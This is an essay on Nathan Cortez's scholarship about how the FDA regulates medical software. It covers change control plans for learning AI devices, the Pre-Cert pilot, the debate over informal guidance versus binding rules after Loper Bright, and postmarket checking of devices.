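# Nathan Cortez on Regulating Medical AI That Learns and Changes

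## Why learning algorithms fit device law badly, and how the FDA approves changes in advance

Nathan Cortez is a law professor at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas who writes about how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical technology, especially software. According to his faculty profile, SMU's *Nathan Cortez*, he worked early in his career at the law firm Arnold & Porter, where his health care work included FDA enforcement. The profile lists publications going back to a 2006 article on the FDA's regulation of press releases. His writing on new medical technology includes *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) and *Chat M.D.* (2026). In this work he asks how an agency should oversee a technology that keeps changing, when Congress wrote the agency's statute for products that mostly stay the same. Software that keeps learning after it is sold is a clear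 case of this problem, and the FDA's main answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker lists future changes and the agency authorizes them along with the device. No title on Cortez's list deals specifically with these plans, so his view of them can only be inferred from his writing on other subjects.

### When software is a device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), gives the example of a program that transcribes clinical notes, which would probably fall outside the FDA's authority but could come under it once the program began suggesting diagnoses. Regulators use the term "software as a medical device" for software that does medical work without being part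 of a physical device. The term covers an app that analyzes smartphone pictures of skin lesions, but not the software built into an ultrasound scanner.

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act excluded software for hospital administration, healthy living, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, as well as some software that advises clinicians. Advice software is excluded only if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This test suits machine learning poorly, because a program's behavior comes from fitting a model to data and the reasons for that behavior may be hard to recover. In 2022 the FDA said that tools based on complex, nontransparent algorithms may not qualify for the exemption,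 though it has since loosened its guidance on such software somewhat.

A device that needs FDA review before sale (premarket review) takes one of three routes. Most AI software is classed as moderate-risk and goes through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows, often without a clinical trial, that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market (the predicate). If a novel product of low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can request De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new device type with special controls. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence and involves the closest review.

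A De Novo grant can lead to later 510(k) clearances. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 40 De Novo grants for AI-enabled devices and found that 22 of them created product codes under which the FDA later issued 181 clearances by 510(k). Many lighter reviews can therefore rely on one careful review, so it matters a good deal which version of a device later makers may compare their own with.

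The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) restates the rules for changing a device already on the market. The maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device," or for a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for devices that went through premarket approval, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplemental application. Makers document smaller changes in their own records. The 510(k) regulation's examples of a significant change are changes in design, material, chemical composition, energy source or manufacturing process, a list written with physical products in mind.

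### Locked and adaptive algorithms

Machine-learning software improves largely by retraining on more data. The FDA addressed this in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The agency expected many changes to such software to involve retraining or a new model architecture, both of which would require premarket review under its existing guidance. A company that retrained its model every quarter could face four submissions a year for what it regards as one product.

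The paper distinguishes two kinds of software. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and does not change with use. Locked algorithms can be complex. The FDA's examples range from look-up tables to complex classifiers, and a neural network trained on a million images is locked once its maker freezes its parameters. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one answer in March and a different one in September. It adapts in two stages. First it learns, for instance from cases newly added to its training data, and later an update puts the new version into use. An algorithm can keep learning on a company's servers for months while patients encounter only the old version, which leaves time for a check before the update.

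Premarket review suits a locked algorithm because the FDA judges evidence from tests of a particular version. If that version never changes, its measured error rate continues to apply to the product on sale, at least for patients and equipment like those in the test. (Accuracy can still slip when patients, equipment or practice change, a problem known as performance drift.) Once an adaptive algorithm has updated itself, the old measurement describes a version no longer in use. A finding of substantial equivalence has the same problem, because the agency compared the predicate with a version that has since been replaced. The Congressional Research Service makes the general point that, under this scheme, the FDA evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged.

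Software can also adapt separately at each site, so if it learns from local patients, 20 hospitals may end up with 20 different devices under one authorization. Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?*, which covers a 2024 industry conference, reports that Troy Tazbaz, who headed the FDA's digital health center, asked what the agency should do when a product causes an adverse event at one site but is fine at the other 19. Tazbaz traced the difficulty to rules dating from 1976 and written for "a very, very different type of product." Diane Johnson of Johnson & Johnson was less troubled. She pointed out that makers of joint implants have long dealt with outcomes that differ between hospitals by retraining surgeons or redesigning an instrument. The comparison is only partly fair, because an implant of a given model is the same in every hospital when the investigation begins,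 whereas investigators of locally adapted software would first have to establish which device they were looking at.

The FDA mostly took the blunt approach of authorizing only locked algorithms and reviewing each significant change as it came. The paperwork delays improvements, including fixes for groups of patients on whom the software performs badly.

### The 2019 proposal

The FDA proposed instead that a maker describe future changes to a device in its first application, so that the agency could review the description along with the device. The FDA had already reviewed modification plans for certain genetic sequencing tests, which provided a modest precedent. The proposal also relied on Pre-Cert, a pilot program that assessed companies in order to lighten the review of their products. The agency issued the paper for discussion only, not even as draft guidance, and warned that it might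 need new authority from Congress to carry out the proposal fully.

A maker would submit two documents. One, the "pre-specifications," would state how the algorithm may change from the original device, a range the agency called the "region of potential changes." These changes could affect performance (fewer missed breast lesions on the same kind of mammogram), inputs (images from another manufacturer's scanners) or, within limits, intended use (children as well as adults).

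The "algorithm change protocol" would state how the maker gets there safely, under four headings:

- Data management: which new cases qualify for training, how the maker establishes the correct answer for each, and how it keeps test cases away from training cases.
- Retraining: which components of the model may change, and what result triggers a full evaluation.
- Performance evaluation: the measures, the statistical plan, the targets a revised version must reach and, where appropriate, tests with clinicians using the software.
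- Update procedures: how often new versions appear, whether every site gets the same one, how the maker tracks versions and how users hear about them.

If a maker evaluates ten successive versions of its software on the same test cases, information about those cases leaks into its choices, and the scores begin to overstate how well the software performs. The FDA therefore wanted protocols to include measures against leakage whenever a maker reuses test data.

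Once the device was on sale, the maker would check each retrained version against both documents. If the change stayed within them, the maker would record it and release the new version without further FDA review. If the intended use stayed the same but the plan needed adjusting, the agency might do a "focused review" of the revised plan. A change that went beyond the authorized intended use would need a new submission. Makers would also report periodically on their updates and how the software performed in practice.

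The paper's hypothetical cases show that a plan covers an improvement only if it includes a way to test that improvement. In one case, software monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm at the onset of instability. Its plan allows changes that reduce false alarms while maintaining or improving sensitivity. A retrained version does this on an independent data set, so the maker may release it. In another case, retraining changes neither the false-alarm rate nor the sensitivity, but the maker notices that the new version can sound the alarm 15 minutes before instability begins. This might be more valuable clinically, but it falls outside the plan because the agreed tests measured detection of instability already present, and the maker now wants to claim that the software predicts it.

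In 2019, the FDA was willing to approve some changes of use in advance. Another hypothetical product checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the software could also alert nurses once it passed a set performance threshold. Retraining it to find pneumonia would probably require a new submission, because that is a different clinical task with a different standard of correctness. Similarly, a plan for software that tracks how scars heal could not be extended to diagnosing melanoma.

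The software in use does not rewrite itself in any of these cases. In a scenario about a skin-lesion app, the copy that learns from real-world photographs is explicitly one the maker has not distributed. The agency acknowledged that the validation process might be "fully automated," but its examples describe a series of locked versions, each tested before release.

### The statute and the current guidance

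In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the authority it had lacked to approve device changes in advance. The provision, now 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, applies to all devices, with or without AI. If the FDA has authorized a change control plan for a device, its maker can make changes consistent with the plan without filing the supplement or new 510(k) that those changes would otherwise require.

The FDA may authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. The natural reading is that a company cannot market a weak product on the promise that it will improve through learning. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan.

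A further clause allows later applicants to use as a predicate only the version of a device that the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one changed under the plan. Without this rule, a competitor could claim equivalence to a retrained version that the agency had never examined, and the competitor's product could then serve as the predicate for another. Because many AI devices trace their clearance back to a handful of De Novo grants, unreviewed changes could have spread widely.

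The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the details. The FDA issued a draft of this guidance in April 2023, a final text in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. A plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the characteristics and performance the changed device should have. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and sets acceptance criteria in advance. It keeps the four headings of the 2019 scheme. The impact assessment, which was not a separate part of that scheme, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will contain the risks. The FDA wants testing to use data not used in training, generally from several sites other than those that supplied the training data.

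Sandalow and colleagues slightly overstate the requirement when they say a plan "must" include these three parts under the 2022 law and the guidance. The statute does not list them, and the guidance, by its own terms, binds neither the agency nor the public. A maker could propose a different arrangement, though one that wants prompt authorization has good reason to use the recommended format. The guidance also covers De Novo devices, while the section Congress added mentions only approved and cleared ones. For De Novo devices, the agency relies on another provision and expects to write special controls, which may include requirements for the plan.

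A plan may cover automatic updates. The 2024 text expressly includes devices whose software changes the model automatically, which the FDA equates with "continuous learning," along with devices whose changes people implement and devices that combine the two. An adaptive algorithm therefore has a lawful but narrow way to the market. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review that discusses the August 2025 version, warns that an authorized plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The agency seems to have grown stricter about use since 2019. According to Sandalow and colleagues, it has indicated that changes must stay within the device's intended use and its indications, meaning the conditions, patients and settings its maker named.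 An extension from adults to children, which the 2019 paper contemplated, would be hard to reconcile with that limit.

### An invented example: a retinal-screening tool

In an invented example, a company sells a locked program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and works with one make of camera. The program's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. The company's authorized plan lets it retrain the program for a second camera, provided the new version reaches a sensitivity of at least 87% and a specificity of at least 90% on photographs from that camera.

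The company gathers photographs, has specialists grade them, reserves some for testing and retrains the program on the rest. Suppose the test set contains 200 people with the disease and 800 without. The plan then allows up to 26 missed cases and 80 false alarms. The retrained version correctly identifies 89% of the people with the disease and 91% of those without it, so it misses 22 cases and raises 72 false alarms. The company records the change, revises the labeling, tells its users and releases the program without a new FDA submission.

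A version scoring 86% and 96% could not be released, even though it makes only 60 errors in all, compared with 94, because the plan sets two minimum scores and a version must meet both. Teaching the program to detect glaucoma as well would fall outside the plan, whatever its scores, just as pneumonia did for the feeding-tube software. Glaucoma is a different disease, with its own standard of correctness and its own risks from errors.

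Whether a new version passes depends partly on how the company words its criteria. With 200 affected people in the test, a measured sensitivity of 89% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 84% to 93%. This plan applies its 87% floor to the measured score, so the version passes. It would have failed if the plan had required the bottom of that range to clear 87%. If the original program scored 93% on the old camera, the floor would also let the company replace it with a noticeably worse version and stay within the plan.

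A real plan shows one way to close that gap. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a locked program for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease. The FDA had authorized the plan along with the original device. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity endpoints as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients to confirm that the update performed no worse.

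### How many devices, and how many plans

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, updated on September 4, 2026, holds 1,614 authorizations decided through June of that year. Alshahrani counted 1,553 by 510(k) clearance (96.2%), 40 by De Novo classification and 21 by premarket approval. The pace is still rising, with 335 authorizations in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. The list counts some devices more than once, because a new version that goes through its own submission gets its own entry. Merging entries by maker and product name leaves 1,195 devices. The difference gives some indication of how often makers return to the agency with a revised product, and change control plans could reduce those submissions.

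So far, few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports research in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. These figures are difficult to reconcile. If both were right and covered the same field, the other 626 devices in the larger study would have only 15 plans among them, so the two teams probably counted plans differently. The 5.4% figure is the better one for the field because the larger study covers nearly all the listed devices for its three years.

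Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that there must be barriers to obtaining them that no one has yet identified. The public record of the plans is also incomplete, with a modification protocol reported for 83% of them and an impact assessment for 72%.

The FDA has provided for devices that learn continuously, but it appears to have authorized few or none. In 2024, when about 950 AI devices had been authorized, Fierce Biotech reported that the agency had yet to approve one that could update itself over time. Little seems to have changed by 2026. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper proposing a system for governing adaptive medical AI after it reaches the market, describes marketed devices as "generally locked" after authorization. That wording allows for exceptions, and the FDA's list of AI devices would not reveal them, because it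 gives only the decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code, not whether the algorithm changes in use.

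## Cortez's case against relying on provisional guidance

The FDA sets out most of what it expects of a change control plan in nonbinding guidance. Cortez criticized long reliance on such documents years before the agency proposed the plans. Cortez argued in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that an agency may adopt informal warnings as a cautious first response to a new technology and then keep relying on them for decades.

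### How a temporary policy becomes permanent

Cortez borrows the idea of disruption from business theory, where a disruptive innovation displaces existing products or firms, as the Ford Model T did. He uses "regulatory disruption" for what happens to an agency when a new product falls within its jurisdiction but fits its existing rules badly. Medical software is a good example because the law treats it as a device under rules written for physical products.

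Traditionally, an agency in this position can make a binding rule after public notice and comment, or bring a case against a particular company. Cortez observes that most scholars would have the agency hold back. In 2011, the law professor Tim Wu went further and recommended that agencies rely on "threats," his term for informal warnings of possible action. A threat takes fewer resources than a rule, is easy to revise, and carries less risk of writing a mistaken judgment into law.

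Cortez argues that a flexible first approach can "calcify" over time into a weak default. This might happen because companies design their products around the informal policy and would resist a stricter one, while the agency has no deadline and turns to more urgent work. Cortez thinks such inertia is hard to break without an outside shock, usually a tragedy or some other massive failure. If he is right, regulators tend to adopt firm rules after the harm those rules might have prevented.

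### Software at the FDA, the Internet at the FCC

Cortez's main example is the FDA's treatment of software, which he recounts in a companion article, *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (2014). In 1987, partly in response to several deaths caused by the first software-operated radiation machines, the FDA published a draft policy on computer products. It relied on the draft for 18 years, while software spread through medicine, and never finalized it or issued comprehensive software regulations. In 2005 it withdrew the draft without replacing it. When smartphone apps arrived, the agency again turned to nonbinding guidance, issuing a draft in 2011 and a final version in 2013. Cortez thought the agency was repeating its mistake, and he pointed to newer radiation software accidents that resembled those of the 1980s.

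Patients may not notice that oversight is weak. Cortez said in SMU's *Booming mobile health app market needs robust FDA oversight* that most consumers assume the FDA has reviewed any app they can get from a trusted retailer, though it usually has not.

As a contrasting example, Cortez uses the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. Brito (2014) describes the events in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*. In 2004 the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, called on the industry in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms," including users' freedom to reach the applications of their choice. The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and settled the case in 2005 for $15,000. It turned Powell's principles into a policy statement the same year, enforced the statement against Comcast in 2008,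 and adopted binding rules in 2010. Cortez approves of this sequence because the threats led to law within a few years.

The sequence was more complicated than that, because a federal appeals court had thrown out the Comcast order earlier in 2010, holding that the FCC had no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service. The same court struck down the core of the binding rules in January 2014. The FCC adopted new rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and brought them back in 2024, but in January 2025 another appeals court held that the FCC lacked the authority to impose them. So the FCC did roughly what Cortez recommends, and 20 years after Powell's speech there was still no lasting federal ban on blocking.

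### Wu's case for threats

Wu's position is stronger than the FDA's history makes it look. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends threats only under "high uncertainty," when a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear and still changing. In passages that Brito quotes, he reasons that an agency that doesn't use threats has two choices. It can make law, which invites long litigation and will probably last a long time despite resting on poorly developed facts. Or it can ignore the area and give up public oversight during what may be a critical period in the industry's development. A threat lets the agency influence companies before they commit to a design, and lets it change its mind as it learns more. Wu concedes that informal methods are much harder to justify once an industry has settled.

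By that standard, an 18-year-old draft is a poor example of what Wu defends. Wu also requires a threat to give some warning of agency action, and he expressly excludes "mere policy guidelines." A draft policy with little enforcement behind it looks more like a guideline than a threat, though Cortez thinks the FDA's approach to software fits the threat framework "strikingly well."

Wu's test gives an agency a reason to stop relying on threats once the industry settles, but nothing obliges the agency to notice when it has. Medical software has also never really settled. It went from controlling radiation machines to running on phones to learning from data, and at each stage an official could honestly have said that the facts were still unclear.

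Jerry Brito, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objects to threats because they are too powerful. Madison River, for example, paid without admitting wrongdoing or even that the FCC had authority over the matter. Brito also rejects Wu's choice between making law and doing nothing, since an agency short of facts can hold workshops, open a formal inquiry, or begin a rulemaking and later halt it. This is a fair point, though an inquiry protects nobody while it is under way. Brito's complaint is compatible with Cortez's, because a company that expects enforcement will treat a warning as law, without the chance to contest it that a rulemaking would have provided, while a company that expects none can ignore it.

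### What two cases can establish

Cortez claims that informal policies can harden into weak defaults, and the FDA's software policy is enough to show that this can happen. Showing how often it happens would take more than his two cases. Adam Thierer, in a history of informal governance of information technology in the United States, calls this approach the "new norm", so there are plenty of other cases to examine. Cortez's two cases, the FDA and the FCC, also differ in more than the choice between threats and rules. The FCC had to settle a fairly narrow question about how network owners treat traffic, whereas the FDA faced software in almost every kind of device.

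The FDA did somewhat more than the fate of its 1987 draft policy suggests. In 1996 it issued a binding regulation on how companies design and manufacture devices, which required them to validate their software where appropriate. Cortez's claim that shocks break regulatory inertia also needs qualifying. The radiation deaths of the 1980s were the sort of tragedy he expects to have that effect, but the policy they produced was only a draft.

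FDA's recent conduct gives mixed evidence of inertia. Its *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance* lists a 1993 enforcement policy for X-ray equipment that the agency did not withdraw until March 2026. In digital health it has lately moved much faster. In January 2026 it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as McCarty (2026) reported in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*. The same month it revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG, presents those revisions as reassuring for digital health companies. For a company that has planned around a guidance document, sudden withdrawal may be a greater nuisance than neglect.

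### Remedies

Cortez argues that an agency worried about regulating too early or wrongly need not write permanent rules at once. It can try out timing rules or different means of enforcement, or vary its usual tools in some other way. If it chooses threats, it should use them only briefly before taking "more decisive, legally binding action." His companion article adds a more modest remedy, a regulatory "feedback loop" in which the FDA identifies and corrects its past shortcomings. The agency should update drafts that become obsolete and enforce the principles it declares enforceable.

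Sofia Ranchordás, a scholar of administrative law, works out the timing tools in more detail in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2015). She writes mostly about platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, but intends the argument to apply more widely. She recommends experimental regulations, temporary rules that a regulator tries out on a small scale and evaluates at the end of a set period. She also discusses sunset and sunrise clauses. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a given date unless the regulator renews it. A sunrise clause delays a rule until a given date, and until specified conditions hold, so that innovators know what is coming and have time to adjust.

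A sunset clause is the most direct answer to calcification. If the FDA's 1987 draft had come with a five-year limit, the agency would have had to decide in 1992 whether to renew it, revise it or let it expire. But a deadline cannot guarantee a good decision, and the FDA might have let the draft lapse without replacing it, as it did in 2005.

Experimenting with binding rules is also difficult under present law. A similar proposal, *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (2025), recommends "policy sandboxes," experimental regimes with closer oversight and settings that a regulator can adjust. It also recommends that Congress replace parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, so that agencies can make rules faster and revise them more often.

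### The FDA's three experiments

By the time Cortez next examined the subject at length, the FDA had begun to experiment. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, Cortez (2019) assessed three shifts in how the agency oversaw digital products. Cortez's summary of the article for a 2018 conference describes them in some detail.

- From premarket to postmarket scrutiny: the FDA would exempt lower-risk digital devices from premarket review and use data gathered after sale in clearing new product functions.
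- From products to firms: under Pre-Cert, a company that had shown "a culture of quality and organizational excellence" could bring certain products to market after a lighter review, or none.
- From government to outside reviewers: independent certifiers would check firms' compliance, partly because the FDA has long lacked the staff and expertise to examine sophisticated software in depth.

For AI, the FDA promised that companies certified under Pre-Cert would be able to make "minor changes" to their devices "without having to make submissions each time." A change control plan offers much the same relief, but the FDA grants it after reviewing the intended changes and the tests each must pass, whereas under Pre-Cert it would have relied on its assessment of the company. A company with an excellent record and a vague idea of its next update might have done well under Pre-Cert but would struggle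 to get a plan authorized.

Cortez described the three shifts as departures from long-standing precedents for drugs and devices, and argued that these experiments needed evaluation. The case for this is strong, because each shift loosens or moves a check that the FDA used to make itself, on each product, before sale. Unless someone compares results under the old and new arrangements, nobody will know whether the new ones catch the same faults.

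Cortez had been questioning Pre-Cert since it began. The FDA launched the program in July 2017, and that August he published "Questions About the FDA's New Framework for Digital Health" on the *Health Affairs* blog with two other health law scholars, Nicolas Terry and Glenn Cohen, according to his curriculum vitae.

### How Pre-Cert turned out

The pilot ended in September 2022 with a report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), in which FDA conceded a good deal. FDA had planned to assemble "mock" applications that combined the appraisal of the company with a streamlined review, and to test whether they gave reviewers as sound a basis for a decision as ordinary applications did. Ordinary reviews would still decide whether a product reached the market, so the test posed little risk to patients.

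The pilot was also limited by its small size and the FDA's legal authority. The FDA enrolled only nine companies because a federal agency needs White House approval to ask ten or more the same questions. It could formally use the new approach only for De Novo classification, and few of the participants' devices qualified. Any special controls it wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to every later device that claimed equivalence, including devices from companies outside the pilot. The agency could not require participants to provide extra information, and although they volunteered a lot, it came in forms that were hard to compare.

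When the FDA applied the method to past submissions, it found that reviewers could work with either a bare statement that a company was certified or a full report on its appraisal, but that a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. The agency's main conclusion was that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing authority and that a new system would require legislation.

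In 2018 three senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, told the FDA that it was exceeding its powers. The agency responded by tying the Pre-Cert pilot to the De Novo process. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that this diluted the pilot. He still likes the idea and blames the agency for not involving Congress. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early that the FDA lacked the authority and now felt vindicated.

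The evaluation that Cortez called for never properly took place. The pilot established that the FDA lacked the legal power to run the program as planned, but it did not answer the more interesting question of whether the FDA can safely judge companies instead of products.

### Applying the argument to change control plans

Applying Cortez's argument to change control plans is inference. His curriculum vitae lists talks on AI at the FDA in 2019 and 2022. He may have discussed the plans in those talks, but the titles don't show what he thought of them.

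The plans do well by Cortez's standard for timing, since Congress passed the statute less than four years after the FDA's discussion paper. Congress acted three months after the Pre-Cert report and gave the FDA the narrower of the two ways to spare AI companies repeated submissions. The safeguards, including the limit on which version can serve as a predicate, are binding because they are in the statute.

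The statute leaves many details open, including how much test data a company needs and how strict its acceptance criteria should be. The FDA addresses these in guidance, where the worry about weak defaults has some merit. If the FDA authorizes early plans with lenient thresholds, later applicants will expect the same, and the agency may find it awkward to ask for more.

An authorized plan is still more legally binding than the 1987 draft, because a company that makes a significant change to its device outside the plan's terms needs a new submission. The FDA can require strict terms for individual devices even while its general standards remain informal. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether it treats similar companies alike, especially because the public record of the plans is incomplete. The agency has at least kept the guidance current, as Cortez's feedback loop requires, with the latest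 update in 2025.

If the FDA strictly followed his 2014 advice, it would now move the settled parts of its guidance into a regulation. An obvious candidate is the separation of training data from test data, which hardly anyone disputes. Technical details that change quickly could stay in guidance, preferably with an expiry date.

### Whether binding rules have become riskier

Companies can challenge a regulation in court, and since 2014 the courts have become less deferential to agencies. On June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

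Cortez (2024), in *Inter-Loper*, expected little change in doctrine. Courts can still give weight to an agency's experience under *Skidmore* (1944), and he cited research in which agencies won about 75% of cases under either standard. He was more concerned that lower courts might read the ruling as permission to discount agency expertise when they see fit. Even before the ruling, a judge in Texas had invalidated the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, more than 20 years after the agency granted it. Cortez also noted that many people considered one new FDA rule vulnerable. The rule regulated laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and uses, as medical devices.

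A federal judge struck down that rule nationwide in 2025, and the government did not appeal, according to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*. The episode supports Cortez's diagnosis but makes his remedy look riskier. For decades the FDA had mostly chosen not to enforce device law against these tests, and that informal policy became entrenched much as he describes. When the agency finally tried to replace it with binding law, it lost in court and was left with neither the rule nor a credible threat of issuing one.

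Most health litigation has been calmer. The same essay counts more than 4,000 citations of *Loper Bright* in court opinions and filings during the first year, but only a few hundred were in cases involving a federal health agency. Most courts that cited it did so in passing or said it did not affect the outcome. In *FDA After Loper Bright*, Lietzan (2026) considers the alarm overblown. She argues that most challenges to the FDA do not concern its reading of a statute, and that courts should still review its work deferentially when it makes policy under clear authority from Congress.

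On her account, a regulation about change control plans would be fairly safe in court. Congress expressly authorized the plans and listed performance requirements among the things the FDA may demand in them, so judges would have little reason to doubt the agency's authority over them. The laboratory-test rule, by contrast, depended on a disputed reading of the word "device."

One incentive to make rules has weakened, however. Under *Chevron*, courts usually gave more deference to an agency's reading of a statute if the agency had adopted it through notice and comment rather than in guidance. Courts no longer owe either that kind of deference, so an agency gains less from rulemaking, which takes years and will probably lead to a lawsuit. But companies must still obey a regulation whether or not they expect the agency to act, and this matters most to Cortez. Keeping policy informal doesn't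 keep an agency out of court either. The FCC ended up there after it enforced its policy statement against Comcast.

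## Who should check a device once it is in use

The first of the three experiments that Cortez assessed in 2019 moved the FDA's scrutiny of digital devices from before sale to after it. This is reasonable only if the later scrutiny takes place. An agency that asks for less evidence before sale accepts more doubt about how well a product works, and patients live with that doubt for as long as the product is on the market unless someone gathers the missing evidence.

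Most of the later evidence would come from ordinary care. This is called real-world evidence, meaning evidence from outside typical research settings, such as health records, insurance claims, device registries and data from patients' phones. A randomized trial that a company runs after approval does not count, though it may well be more reliable.

### A loss of accuracy that nobody notices

Even a locked algorithm needs checking after sale, because its performance can drift. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, practice, data inputs and health care infrastructure as causes. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of drift. "Covariate shift" is a change in the patients, as when a clinic that used to screen mostly retired people starts screening people in their forties.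 "Concept drift" is a change in the relation between patients' characteristics and the disease, perhaps because a new treatment alters how the disease looks on a scan.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to screen 10,000 people a year for a disease that 500 of them have. With a sensitivity of 90%, the program finds 450 of the 500 and misses 50. If its sensitivity falls to 80% the next year, it misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 950 healthy people each year, the total number of people flagged falls from 1,400 to 1,350, which a busy hospital would probably attribute to chance. Doctors who examine the flagged patients find the disease in 30% of them, down from 32%.

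The 50 additional missed patients are among the 8,650 people who received a negative result. The hospital will learn about them only if it follows up negative results, either by re-examining a sample of those people or by searching later records for a diagnosis. The maker usually can't do this alone, because hospitals and insurers hold the records.

### The DESI proposal

In *A “DESI” for Devices?*, a chapter in a 2022 book on device regulation, Cortez and the health law scholar Matthew Herder argue that the FDA and manufacturers should no longer be the only ones checking devices in use. They cite research showing that postmarket studies regularly take years and seldom improve on the evidence already available. When a study is late or fails to confirm that a product works, the FDA rarely threatens a fine or withdrawal. Within the agency, the divisions that review new products dominate those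 that monitor old ones, which makes it harder to revisit a decision. Most of the studies they cite concern drugs, so their case is less certain for devices.

The FDA assigned the job of gathering real-world evidence on devices to the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST), a public-private network led by the agency's device center. By 2019 NEST included more than 195 hospitals, 3,942 outpatient clinics and 15 networks of registries. It had approved 20 test cases, including a study of how well the Apple Watch detects irregular heart rhythms. A network like this could identify the missed patients in the screening example by connecting a negative result at one clinic with a later diagnosis at another.

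Herder and Cortez think NEST could make real-world studies more rigorous, but they doubt that this is enough. Its academic researchers may lack the standing to make the FDA reconsider a decision, and it is unclear whether universities with established ties to the agency would be critical enough. NEST also has no formal role in judging the products it gathers evidence on.

Their model is the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation program (DESI). Before 1962, a drug maker had to show only that its product was safe. Congress then required evidence of effectiveness too, but thousands of older drugs already on the market had never been formally evaluated for it. The FDA had too few people to review them, and its staff lacked the prestige to defend unpopular withdrawals. In 1966 the agency contracted the work to the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council.

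Thirty panels, each with a chair and about six experts, read the medical literature and advised the FDA whether each drug was effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. The program covered about 3,400 drugs and more than 16,000 uses, and the FDA announced hundreds of withdrawals. Companies sued, mainly over the FDA's abbreviated procedures. In 1973 the Supreme Court largely upheld the procedures, ruling that a company had to produce substantial evidence that its drug worked before it could insist on a full hearing.

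The DESI panels judged evidence but did no new research. Herder and Cortez propose a "DESI 2.0" for devices, in which NEST or another third party would design and conduct studies, assess the results, and recommend anything from a label change to withdrawal. The FDA would still decide, but because the recommendations would be public, it would need compelling reasons to reject one.

### Legal powers and obstacles

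Herder and Cortez believe that existing law is flexible enough for this. The FDA can already consult expert panels about how to classify a device. It can withdraw a premarket approval based on new information, including information from someone other than the applicant. It can also accredit outside organizations to review 510(k) applications and make nonbinding recommendations. Only eight organizations were accredited in early 2020, and manufacturers rarely used them, even though the FDA cleared devices 29% faster on their recommendation.

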